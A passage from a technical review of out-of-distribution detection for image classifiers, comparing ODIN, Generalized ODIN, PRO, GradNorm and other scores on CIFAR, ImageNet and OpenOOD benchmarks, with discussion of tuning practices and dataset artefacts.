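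| Trained on | OOD images | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, ODIN | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% | 95.3% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 67.8% | 17.3% | 83.0% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 82.2% | 44.3% | 70.4% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 47.2% | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 81.4% | 76.1% | 76.7% |
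| 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 20 classes | 84.1% | 81.1% | 76.6% | 77.8% |

The first row is the result that Liang and colleagues reported in their abstract. The last three rows are closer to what an operator worried about a new species or product would face, and ODIN made little difference in them. It missed almost half of the OOD images on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, its best result of the three, and four out of five in the other two.

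Poor MSP scores alone do not explain these small gains. For the DenseNet trained on 80 classes, MSP accepted 84.4% of resized Tiny ImageNet images and 84.1% of images from the 20 removed classes. ODIN lowered the rate to 46.3% for Tiny ImageNet but only to 81.1% for the removed classes. The tuned settings for the removed classes were $T=1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0002$, the smallest step above zero, which makes the detector almost identical to MSP.

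Liang and colleagues related the difficulty of detection to the distance between datasets, measured by maximum mean discrepancy. This measure compares the average similarity of images within each set with the average similarity between the sets. ODIN's FPR95 rose as the distance from the 80 training classes fell. It was 22.7% on cropped Tiny ImageNet (distance 0.40), 46.3% on the resized version (0.095) and 81.1% on the removed classes (0.057).

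The distances match the order of the detection results, but they do not explain how much performance changes. Most of the fall in distance comes between the cropped and resized images, before most of the loss in performance. The measure compares raw pixels, so it can miss resemblances such as that between a red pepper and an apple. Resizing also leaves traces that may make an image easier to detect.

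The gains also depended on the network. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and cropped Tiny ImageNet as the OOD set, ODIN lowered FPR95 from 38.9% to 23.4% on the 28-layer residual network and from 49.8% to 36.7% on the 40-layer one. On the DenseNet, which classifies CIFAR-10 less accurately than either, ODIN lowered FPR95 to 4.3%. For resized Tiny ImageNet, ODIN improved FPR95 on the 28-layer network but slightly reduced the area under the precision-recall curve with ID as the positive class, from 89.7% to 89.0%.

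The classifier misclassifies many of the ID images that ODIN flags. With a threshold that accepts 80% of CIFAR-10 test images, the DenseNet correctly classified up to 98.5% of the accepted images and about 82% of the rejected ones. Some of these false alarms would therefore be useful to an operator who also wants to catch misclassifications, although MSP is better at detecting them.

### What the perturbation adds to the temperature

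A further experiment tuned ODIN on one OOD set and tested it on the others. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, tuning on cropped LSUN selected a temperature of 1,000 and no perturbation, while tuning on any of the other sets selected the same temperature and $\varepsilon = 0.0014$. Comparing the two settings separates the contributions of ODIN's components:

| OOD images | MSP | $T=1000$ only | $T=1000$ and $\varepsilon=0.0014$ |
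|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 40.7% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6% | 10.4% | 4.8% |
| iSUN | 37.2% | 12.6% | 6.3% |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3% | 8.1% | 13.8% |

Temperature scaling accounts for most of the improvement in every row. The perturbation then halves the remaining FPR95 on three of the sets but makes detection worse on cropped LSUN. It also does so for the 28-layer residual network, raising FPR95 on cropped LSUN from 21.8% to between 28% and 31% under the settings tuned on other sets.

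If the first-order formula holds here, the cropped LSUN photographs must have gradients at least as steep as those of many CIFAR-10 images. But on all three networks trained on CIFAR-100, the best step for the same photographs was 0.0038, one of the largest on the grid. The steepness of an image's gradient can therefore change with the classes that the network has learned.

The perturbation helps most clearly on random noise. On the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, MSP accepted 95.4% of Gaussian noise images as in-distribution, while ODIN accepted only 0.2%. Tuning had selected $T=1$, so the whole improvement came from the perturbation, which had a magnitude of 0.0028.

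The AUROC helps explain such a large change. It was already 81.8% with MSP, so most CIFAR-100 images scored higher than the noise, but the lowest-scoring ones scored lower than nearly all of it. At $T=1$ the perturbation mainly affects uncertain images, so it probably raised the low-scoring CIFAR-100 images above the noise, whose scores moved much less.

### When a perturbation adds information to the logits

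*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) studies a related family of scores. Each image is altered in six mild ways: rotating it 2 degrees, brightening it, adding noise, raising the contrast, blurring it and compressing it. The consistency score is high if the predicted class stays the same and its confidence barely changes.

Part of their argument is a simple inequality. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the two largest logits, and let $\Delta$ be the list of changes in the logits when the image changes. If the predicted class changes, then

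$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2,$$

where $\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$ is the length of $\Delta$, the square root of the sum of its squares. For a rival class to overtake the top one, the fall in the top logit and the rise in the rival's must add up to at least $\gamma$. Two numbers whose squares sum to at most $\lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2$ can add up to at most $\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$. With a gap of 3 and a change of length 2, for example, the label cannot flip, because $2\sqrt2$ is only 2.83.

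The original logits already contain $\gamma$, so a perturbation can add information only through $\Delta$. Kalita and Singh proved that if $\Delta$ is independent of whether the answer is right given the logits, no error detector that also uses consistency can beat the best one based on the logits alone.

ODIN's gradient term adds information beyond the logits only if ID and OOD images with identical logits tend to have different gradients. Liang and colleagues showed the weaker result that gradients tend to differ between ID and OOD images with the same softmax score, but such images can have different logits. The gradient term could also improve detection without adding information, by correcting for a poor choice of score.

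Kalita and Singh tested the condition for error detection. Among images with similar values of $\gamma$, the size of the logit change separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 51.5%, close to guessing. Consistency was therefore almost redundant on ordinary test images, and it was worse than MSP at detecting mistakes in every family of networks.

They also tested OOD images and adversarial attacks on 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The attack in the last column changes each pixel by up to 2/255 to make the classifier fail. All figures are AUROCs.

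| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.0% | 85.3% | 37.0% |
| Consistency, all six changes | 84.1% | 84.4% | 82.9% |
| Consistency, added noise only | 91.0% | 84.6% | 58.3% |

Consistency under added noise detected house-number images better than MSP in 39 of 42 runs, which the researchers had not predicted. It did not beat MSP on CIFAR-100, whose classes are more like the known classes. ODIN's results are similar, with gains on clearly different images but little improvement on similar ones.

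The gain on attacked images is large because the attack raises confidence in a wrong answer. Attacked images therefore score higher than clean ones under MSP, whose AUROC falls below 50%, but a mild change to the image can undo part of the attack. Consistency also helped on CIFAR-10 images corrupted by noise, where the classifiers were badly overconfident. But when Kalita and Singh trained a combined detector on other kinds of corruption and tested it on noise, consistency added only 0.2 points of AUROC.

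This evidence bears on ODIN only indirectly. None of the six changes follows the gradient, and the consistency score treats an image as trustworthy when its score barely moves, whereas ODIN treats a large rise as a sign that the image is in-distribution.

### Lowering the score instead of raising it

Chen and colleagues reversed the direction of ODIN's perturbation. Their method, PRO, changes the pixel values in the direction that lowers the score, repeats this for a few steps and keeps the lowest score it finds. They argue that the scores of ID images fall less than those of OOD images, because training makes the network's output more stable around images like those it was trained on.

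At a high temperature, a single downward step gives $m(x) - \varepsilon\lVert\nabla_x m(x)\rVert_1$ to first order, which is the ODIN formula with a minus sign. It therefore helps to raise scores when ID images have steeper gradients and to lower them when OOD images do.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against CIFAR-100. OpenOOD's version of FPR95, the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD, was 53.1% for MSP, 77.0% for ODIN and 38.2% for PRO applied to MSP. In their view, ODIN does worse because it raises the network's already excessive confidence on OOD images that resemble ID images, while confidence on most ID images is so high that their scores have little room to rise.

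That explanation fits a temperature of 1, at which confident images have almost no gradient, but it is less convincing for ODIN at $T=1000$, where that limit disappears. PRO also worked with temperature scaling, with a false-alarm rate of 41.9%, and Chen and colleagues include $T=1000$ among their settings for this version on CIFAR-10. Differences between their network and the DenseNet may matter as much as the temperature. PRO also takes several steps, which can move an image beyond the range where the first-order formula holds.

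For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-100, PRO raised the average AUROC on near-OOD images only from 80.3% to 80.8%, and the false-alarm rate rose from 54.8% to 56.1%. Chen and colleagues found that perturbations lower the scores of ID images more as the number of classes grows, which removes the advantage PRO relies on.

### Do detectors need gradients at all?

*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) introduced GradNorm, which was inspired by ODIN but uses gradients directly as a score and never alters the image. The score measures how strongly the network's weights would have to change to make the output uniform across the classes. ODIN uses the gradient only to alter the image and takes its score from the output.

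For the weights of the last layer, this gradient has a simple form. With $h$ the activations that enter that layer and $p_k$ the probabilities of the $N$ classes, its norm is

$$\frac{1}{T}\,\lVert h\rVert_1\sum_{k}\left|\frac{1}{N}-p_k\right|.$$

Both factors are available after an ordinary forward pass. In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) tested whether the gradient was needed, using all six pairings of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. GradNorm averaged an AUROC of 90.6%, while the sum over the probabilities alone averaged 93.5%. They concluded that such scores work because of the size of the activations and the shape of the output.

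This criticism does not apply directly to ODIN, because the gradient with respect to the pixels depends on how every layer responds to the image, which cannot be determined from the last layer's activations. Igoe and colleagues' result does suggest testing ODIN more strictly, by comparing it with the best score available from a single forward pass and not only with MSP.

*VMF-GOS* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares the energy score with and without ODIN's perturbation at test time, using classifiers trained on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class has 100 times as many images as the rarest. On a classifier with no special training, the AUROC was 71.52% with the perturbation and 71.53% without it, so the extra passes through the network did not improve detection.

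ODIN raised the AUROC from 70.29% to 77.05% on a classifier trained with Peng and colleagues' own method. That method creates artificial outliers among the network's features and trains the classifier to give them different energies from ID images. Peng and colleagues think this training makes the perturbation more effective. ODIN also added 3 to 6 points for classifiers trained with two common corrections for unequal class sizes, neither of which was designed for OOD detection.

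## Choosing the settings without out-of-distribution examples

Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN's temperature $T$ and step size $\varepsilon$ on 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset they tested it on. An operator who already had 1,000 examples of the OOD inputs could train a classifier to recognise them. Zhang and colleagues list this tuning among the field's "erroneous practices" because it makes results look better than they are.

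### How well ODIN's settings transfer

Liang and colleagues had already argued that the choice of tuning images "appears to be unimportant". Their evidence was the transfer experiment from the previous section, in which six of the seven tuning sets gave the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 identical settings. The seventh, cropped LSUN, gave different settings that raised FPR95 on resized Tiny ImageNet from 7.5% to 14.9%, still far below the rate for MSP.

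The 28-layer residual network was more sensitive to the choice of tuning set. Its FPR95 on iSUN ranged from 21.3% to 28.9% with ODIN, compared with 40.6% with MSP. On cropped LSUN, ODIN lost most of its advantage over MSP with the worst tuning set.

The reply has limited scope because both networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and none of the seven sets closely resembled it. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, tuning on photographs gave $T=1000$ but tuning on noise gave $T=1$, so an operator who tuned on noise would have lost the benefit of temperature scaling. Techapanurak and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, ran the transfer test on a residual network trained on CIFAR-100 and found that ODIN's AUROC did depend on the tuning set.

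### Tuning on one dataset and testing on another

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, made such transfers the whole test. Their procedure, OD-test, uses three datasets:

1. Train the classifier on the source dataset, which counts as ID.
2. Choose the detector's settings and threshold to separate the source from a second dataset.
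3. Measure how accurately the detector separates the source from a third dataset, which it has never met.

The last step weights ID and OOD images equally, so guessing scores 50%. The researchers ran each method on all 308 compatible triplets. Image sizes ranged from 784 values (MNIST digits) to 27,648 values (STL-10 object photographs). For comparison, they ran the usual two-dataset test on 46 pairs.

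The clearest drop was in a plain binary classifier trained to tell the source dataset from the second, which was nearly perfect on those two but fell to 68% on the third. In general, the methods with the most freedom to fit the second dataset dropped the most. ODIN adjusts only a temperature, a step size and a threshold, so it has little room to overfit.

ODIN beat the other methods on the larger and more varied images, but average accuracies on those images were only 60% to 78%. A nearest-neighbour detector working on raw pixels beat both MSP and an ensemble of five networks on average, and it matched or beat every other method on small greyscale pictures. The generative model PixelCNN++ did worse than guessing in some settings. MSP and ODIN both worked better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, even though ResNet-50 was the better classifier on average.

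These accuracies can't be compared with ODIN's published AUROCs. Liang and colleagues set their threshold using only ID images. Shafaei and colleagues set theirs using the second dataset, so a score that ranks the third dataset well can still give low accuracy if the threshold is wrong for that dataset. Part of the drop may therefore come from the threshold rather than from $T$ or $\varepsilon$.

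Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, avoided the threshold by comparing AUROCs, on 16 pairs of datasets. When they allowed themselves no OOD data, they fixed ODIN at $T=1000$ and $\varepsilon=0$. It beat MSP on 14 of the 16 pairs, and tuning on OOD samples left the count at 14. So ODIN did not need OOD examples to beat MSP most of the time, which fits the earlier finding that temperature does most of the work. (The counts ignore margins, so tuning may still have widened the lead.)

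The comparison with the Mahalanobis detector depended more on the amount of training data. This detector measures how far an image's activations lie from the nearest class average, allowing for how the activations normally vary. Untuned ODIN beat it on 4 pairs with the full training set and on 13 with only a tenth of the training images. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis distance, which takes a lot of data to estimate.

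### Generalized ODIN

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, set out to remove OOD data from the tuning altogether. They start from the closed-world assumption. An ordinary classifier gives the probability of a class on the condition that the input is ID. Writing $d_{\mathrm{in}}$ for that condition, the rule for conditional probability gives

$$p(y \mid d_{\mathrm{in}}, x) = \frac{p(y, d_{\mathrm{in}} \mid x)}{p(d_{\mathrm{in}} \mid x)}.$$

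Suppose the apple from the first section has a 0.1 probability of being ID and a 0.09 probability of being both ID and a frog. The classifier's output for "frog" is 0.09/0.1, or 90%. Either probability alone is low enough to reveal that the apple is out-of-distribution, but their quotient is too high to do so.

Learning either quantity directly would take OOD examples. Hsu and colleagues instead build the shape of the fraction into the classifier, by making each logit a quotient:

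$$z_i(x) = \frac{h_i(x)}{g(x)}.$$

Here $h_i$ measures how well the activations in the last hidden layer match class $i$. The researchers tried three measures: the usual inner product with the class weights, the negative squared distance to a class centre, and the cosine of the angle to the class weights. A small extra layer computes the divisor $g$, a single number between 0 and 1, from the same activations. The network trains on ID images with the usual loss, and the detection score is either the largest $h_i$ or $g$.

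Dividing every logit by $g(x)$ is temperature scaling with a temperature learned for each input. If the two best cosines are 0.8 and 0.2, then $g=0.1$ gives logits of 8 and 2, while $g=0.05$ gives 16 and 4. ODIN scores an image after dividing by the temperature, but the largest $h_i$ is a score from before the division, so the temperature affects it only through training.

Hsu and colleagues hope that $h$ and $g$ will both be lower for unfamiliar inputs. Training can reduce the loss by raising the correct $h_i$ or by lowering $g$. Typical images reach a high $h_i$ easily, so training does little to lower $g$ for them. For unusual images $h_i$ stays lower, and lowering $g$ compensates. Hsu and colleagues concede that nothing guarantees this behavior. The formula inspired their fraction, but the fraction doesn't follow from it, because it divides logits instead of probabilities. Doubling both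 $h$ and $g$ for an image leaves its logits unchanged, so the loss alone cannot determine how large each should be. Choosing a cosine for $h$ can limit this freedom, since a cosine never exceeds 1.

The perturbation stays, with a new rule for its size. From six candidate values, the method picks

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\varepsilon} \sum_{x \in \text{ID validation set}} S(\tilde x),$$

the step that raises the scores $S$ of perturbed ID images the most. To first order a longer step always raises the score more, so in effect the rule looks for the point where the step starts to overshoot. It never checks whether OOD images gain less, although the perturbation helps only if they do.

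### What the retrained classifier gains

The table gives FPR95, the share of OOD images accepted, for DenseNets. "ODIN, ID only" uses $T=1000$ and the new rule for choosing $\varepsilon$. The last column shows the cosine version of Generalized ODIN, which uses the same rule. Hsu and colleagues copied the figures for OOD-tuned ODIN from an earlier paper that used the same type of network.

| Trained on | OOD images | MSP | ODIN, OOD-tuned | ODIN, ID only | Generalized ODIN |
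|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 52.6% | 7.6% | 48.1% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, resized | 43.7% | 3.8% | 40.8% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 59.5% | 13.8% | 51.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 77.7% | 57.4% | 40.6% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, resized | 76.3% | 58.8% | 36.0% | 6.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 81.1% | 29.4% | 64.7% | 23.0% |

Generalized ODIN has the lowest rate in every row. Tuning without OOD data seems to hurt ordinary ODIN badly on CIFAR-10, much more than in Liang and colleagues' transfer tests. Some of this may be due to chance differences between the trained networks, since the ID-only figures for resized Tiny ImageNet and LSUN had standard deviations of 16 to 18 points over three training runs. On CIFAR-100, ODIN did better without OOD data on two of the three sets, which must be due to different networks or the wider range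 of step sizes.

Choosing ODIN's settings using only in-distribution data can also make detection worse than with plain maximum softmax probability (MSP). On a 34-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN tuned this way had an average AUROC of 83.6% over eight OOD sets, compared with 89.3% for MSP.

An ablation on the same type of network, without any perturbation, tests the parts of Generalized ODIN separately. "Plain" means $g$ is fixed at 1. The figures are AUROCs averaged over the eight OOD sets.

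| Form of $h$ | CIFAR-10: plain | score $h$ | score $g$ | CIFAR-100: plain | score $h$ | score $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product | 89% | 97% | 97% | 72% | 72% | 57% |
| Distance | 92% | 98% | 95% | 77% | 95% | 47% |
| Cosine | 75% | 98% | 88% | 57% | 94% | 59% |

Training with the divisor usually helps a lot, but $g$ does not behave like the probability of being ID. With 100 classes, scoring with $g$ is close to guessing, even in the two versions where $h$ works well. Hsu and colleagues suspect overfitting. Dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training, raised the result for $g$ in the distance version from 47% to about 82%, but lowered the result for $h$ from 95% to 88%. The plain inner-product network is the MSP baseline, so the comparison with it changes both the score and the training, and the gain on CIFAR-10 may not all be due to $g$.

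The perturbation contributed little by comparison. Adding it to the cosine version raised the average from 94.2% to 96.2% on CIFAR-100 and made practically no difference on CIFAR-10.

The results differ when the OOD images show new classes in a familiar style. Hsu and colleagues trained a network on photographs of 173 classes from DomainNet, which shows the same 345 classes in several styles. On photographs of the other 172 classes, MSP had an AUROC of 75.1%, ODIN 69.9% and Generalized ODIN 69.8%. On sketches of the known classes, the order was reversed, with MSP at 75.5%, ODIN at 80.7% and Generalized ODIN at 84.5%. By the usual convention, a detector should flag the new classes and accept the sketches, so a higher AUROC is a worse result on the sketches. ODIN and Generalized ODIN therefore did worse than MSP on both sets.

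### What retraining costs

Unlike ODIN, Generalized ODIN requires the training data and a new network, which must then repeat any checks the old one had passed. The new network is also slightly less accurate at classification. With the cosine version, the residual network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 78.5% to 75.8%, or from 78.2% to 77.2% when both networks used dropout. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by about 0.1 points.

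Hsu and colleagues chose $\varepsilon$ using the same ID images they later used for testing. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) objects that reusing the CIFAR validation sets in this way may inflate results. The effect is probably small here, because the images are only used to choose between six values and no OOD images are used.

### Stand-ins for the unknown

A post-hoc detector can be tuned on substitutes for real OOD data. *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?* (2021) tuned ODIN on random noise and on ID images altered by averaging two together or by cutting one into 16 patches and shuffling them. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) used synthetic OOD data derived from ID data to set its score's only parameter, and got nearly the same value as with several real OOD datasets.

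Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, remove some of the training classes at random, train a new network on the rest, and treat the removed classes as OOD. They repeat this with different random choices, then apply the settings that work best on average to the original network. For CIFAR-10, they trained 50 extra networks.

The choice of stand-in matters more for some detectors than for others. Mondal and colleagues tested detectors on a CIFAR-10 network, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD test set. A nearest-neighbour score reached an AUROC of 89.6% whether they tuned it on Gaussian noise or on held-out classes. VRA, which reshapes the activations using three parameters, reached 71.8% when tuned on noise and 86.2% when tuned on held-out classes. This matches an earlier finding by Shafaei and colleagues that an unrepresentative tuning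 set hurts the most flexible methods most.

That study did not include ODIN, but held-out classes might be a poor choice for tuning it. When Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on the 20 classes removed from CIFAR-100, it became almost identical to MSP. An operator who kept those settings would have lost ODIN's large gains on images less similar to the training data.

### Separate validation classes or fixed defaults

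Most benchmark studies now tune on real OOD images whose classes don't overlap with the test classes. In OpenOOD, Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,000 ID images and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes for the CIFAR tests, and 5,000 ID images and 1,763 OpenImage-O images for ImageNet. The software tries each setting and keeps the one with the best validation AUROC. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) follows a similar protocol, and *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses OpenOOD's own validation images.

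This removes the worst of the leak, but not all of it. The rest of Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O serve as test sets, so the test pictures show new classes in a style already used for tuning. The amount of tuning can also differ between methods. The Anti-coherence paper tried 80 combinations of settings for its own method on ImageNet and three for ReAct.

The alternative is to fix the settings in advance. For ODIN, $T=1000$ with no perturbation is easier to defend as a default, because the gains level off at high temperatures while the best $\varepsilon$ varies with the network and the data. Tajwar and colleagues found that ODIN can perform worse than MSP when $\varepsilon$ is positive but untuned.

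## Retests on shared benchmarks

Researchers who propose a detector usually pick their own test images. Zhang and colleagues charted the settings of more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of datasets, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. OpenOOD instead runs every method on the same networks and images.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) published the first version of *OpenOOD*, with 35 methods. They ran each method only once, and some methods trained on extra OOD images that shared classes with the OOD test images. Version 1.5, from 2023, removes that overlap, covers 40 methods and repeats each training run three times, except on the full ImageNet. The two versions differ on whether in-distribution or OOD images count as positive, so their FPR95 figures are not comparable, but this choice does not affect AUROC.

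### The design of OpenOOD v1.5

The benchmark has four ID datasets, each with its own near and far groups. ImageNet-1K is the standard 1,000-class ImageNet, and ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset that requires less computation.

| ID dataset | Network | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
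| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are residual networks with 18 and 50 layers. Textures contains photographs of patterned surfaces, and the iNaturalist images show plants. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes the usual 1,000 classes.

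Every near group includes a set from the same source as the ID data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for example, both come from the Tiny Images collection, so a detector cannot tell them apart by picture style alone. Zhang and colleagues also removed 1,305 Places365 images that overlapped with the known classes, in addition to the Tiny ImageNet images mentioned earlier. They tuned each method on separate validation images whose classes do not appear in the test sets.

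### Faulty images in ODIN's original tests

OpenOOD leaves out the resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, two of the datasets that produced ODIN's large published gains. In *CSI* (2020), Tack, Mo and colleagues found that incorrect resizing had left artefacts in these images, which simple statistics of the input can detect. *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2021) reports the same fault and shows visible examples. A detector can do well on such images by reacting to the artefacts and may still miss an artefact-free photograph of a new class.

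Tack and colleagues made corrected versions and tested several detectors on both, with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset. One detector scores images with a network trained to recognise how far a picture has been rotated. Another is their own method, CSI, which trains a network to tell images apart from each other and from rotated copies of themselves. The figures are AUROCs.

| Detector | LSUN, faulty | LSUN, fixed | Tiny ImageNet, faulty | Tiny ImageNet, fixed |
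|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, ordinary classifier | 90.7% | 87.5% | 88.3% | 87.4% |
| Rotation prediction | 89.2% | 77.7% | 90.5% | 83.2% |
| CSI, trained without labels | 97.5% | 90.3% | 97.6% | 93.3% |

MSP lost at most 3.2 points on the fixed images, while rotation prediction lost up to 11.5. The artefacts had therefore helped some detectors much more than they helped the MSP baseline, which makes a new method's advantage over MSP look larger than it is. On Tiny ImageNet, rotation prediction beat MSP on the faulty images but lost to it on the fixed ones.

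These tests did not include ODIN, so they don't show how much of its gain came from the artefacts. The artefacts cannot explain all of the gain, because ODIN did just as well on images that Liang and colleagues had cropped instead of resized.

### MSP, mild temperature scaling and ODIN

OpenOOD tests temperature scaling in two forms, the mild version of Guo and colleagues and ODIN. Both use the same trained classifiers as MSP, so only the score differs. These are the AUROCs from version 1.5:

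| ID dataset | OOD group | MSP | Mild temperature scaling | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 88.03% | 88.09% | 82.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.73% | 90.97% | 87.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.27% | 80.90% | 79.90% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 77.76% | 78.74% | 79.28% |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 83.34% | 83.69% | 80.27% |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 90.13% | 90.82% | 91.71% |
| ImageNet-1K | near | 76.02% | 77.14% | 74.75% |
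| ImageNet-1K | far | 85.23% | 87.56% | 89.47% |

ODIN does worse than MSP on near-OOD images in all four cases and better on far-OOD images in three. It does worse on far-OOD images only for CIFAR-10, where Liang and colleagues reported their best-known result. Mild temperature scaling beats MSP in all eight comparisons, though its gain of 0.06 points on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 is too small to matter.

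The maximum logit offers a way to guess which part of ODIN does the damage. As an earlier section explained, a very high temperature should rank images in nearly the same order as the largest logit, so the maximum logit is a stand-in for ODIN without the perturbation. Its AUROC on near-OOD images was 87.52% for CIFAR-10, 82.90% for ImageNet-200 and 76.46% for ImageNet-1K. All three are well above ODIN's figures and within a point of MSP's. On far-OOD images for ImageNet-1K, the maximum logit reached 89.57% and ODIN 89.47%. So the high temperature alone probably accounts for ODIN's gain on far-OOD images there, and the perturbation probably causes most of its loss on near-OOD ones. (The OpenOOD software picks ODIN's settings on validation images, and it may not have picked a very high temperature every time.)

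The perturbation also takes time. In the first version of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues measured 267 seconds for ODIN and 77 seconds for MSP on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, close to the fourfold difference expected from ODIN's extra passes through the network.

ODIN did better on ImageNet in that first version. Its AUROC on near-OOD images was 73.2%, against 69.3% for MSP, whereas MSP ranked higher in version 1.5. Both versions used a ResNet-50, but their near groups contained entirely different datasets. The 2022 near group included iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, which version 1.5 moved to the far group. It also included ImageNet-O, whose makers selected images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, which puts MSP at a disadvantage. ODIN's ranking against MSP on near-OOD data can therefore depend on which images the benchmark's designers call near.

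### Later methods and the lack of a winner

ReAct and ASH, the two best methods on ImageNet-1K that leave the classifier's weights unchanged, alter the network's activations before computing a score. ReAct caps unusually large activations at a fixed value. ASH removes a large share of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest. The nearest-neighbour score measures how far an image's activations are from those of the training images. Generalized ODIN, from the previous section, requires retraining the network.

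| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 77.8% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| ODIN | 82.9% | 88.0% | 79.3% | 74.8% | 89.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6% | 93.0% | 82.4% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 80.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 80.6% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| Generalized ODIN | 89.1% | 95.5% | 85.7% | 70.8% | 85.5% |

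ASH has the best results in both ImageNet-1K columns and the worst in both CIFAR-10 columns. On near-OOD images, the nearest-neighbour score beats MSP by 2.6 points for CIFAR-10 but trails it by 4.9 points for ImageNet-1K. Generalized ODIN does very well on far-OOD images for the two CIFAR datasets. For ImageNet-1K, it barely improves on MSP on far-OOD images and is 5 points worse on near-OOD images. It also lowers classification accuracy, from 77.3% to 74.5% on CIFAR-100.

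Zhang and colleagues concluded that no single method performs best everywhere, which they attribute partly to the inconsistent testing that OpenOOD is meant to replace. A method developed on ImageNet alone will tend to suit ImageNet.

Most of the progress since MSP has also been on far-OOD images. On ImageNet-1K, ASH improves on MSP by 10.5 points for far-OOD images but only 2.2 for near-OOD images. On ImageNet-200, mild temperature scaling ranked first on near-OOD images among the 20 scores that work on an already trained classifier, and MSP ranked second. Switching detectors has therefore gained little for operators who expect new classes to resemble the old ones.

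One change to classifier training helped more. AugMix, which blends each training image with altered copies of itself, raised near-OOD AUROC for ImageNet-1K from 76.0% to 77.5% with MSP and from 78.2% to 82.2% with ASH, the best result of any combination in the benchmark. Researchers developed AugMix to help classifiers handle blurred or noisy images, not to detect new classes.

### Blurred and restyled images of known classes

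In the standard tests, all in-distribution (ID) images look much like the training data. Zhang and colleagues also ran what they call full-spectrum tests, which add ID images that show the known classes but look different from the training data: 10,000 images with blur, noise and other corruptions; renditions of the known classes in other styles; and newly collected photographs of those classes.

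On ImageNet-1K, MSP's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% for near-OOD images and from 85.2% to 72.3% for far-OOD images. Most other methods also lost more than 10 points on the near group. MOS, which first sorts images into broad groups of classes, lost the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%. AugMix helped again, and combining it with SHE, a score that compares an image's activations with a stored pattern for each class, gave 69.7%, the highest near-OOD AUROC in these tests.

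Zhang and colleagues object to detectors that flag a blurred image of a dog, because a person would still call it a dog and because the flag withholds an answer that may be right. The objection is fair when the answer is right, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 76% on the ordinary test images to 54% on the full ID set, which includes altered images. Many of the flags counted as errors would have stopped a wrong answer. The full-spectrum score counts them the same way as flags on blurred dogs that the classifier had labelled correctly.

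### Known classes inside the OOD test sets

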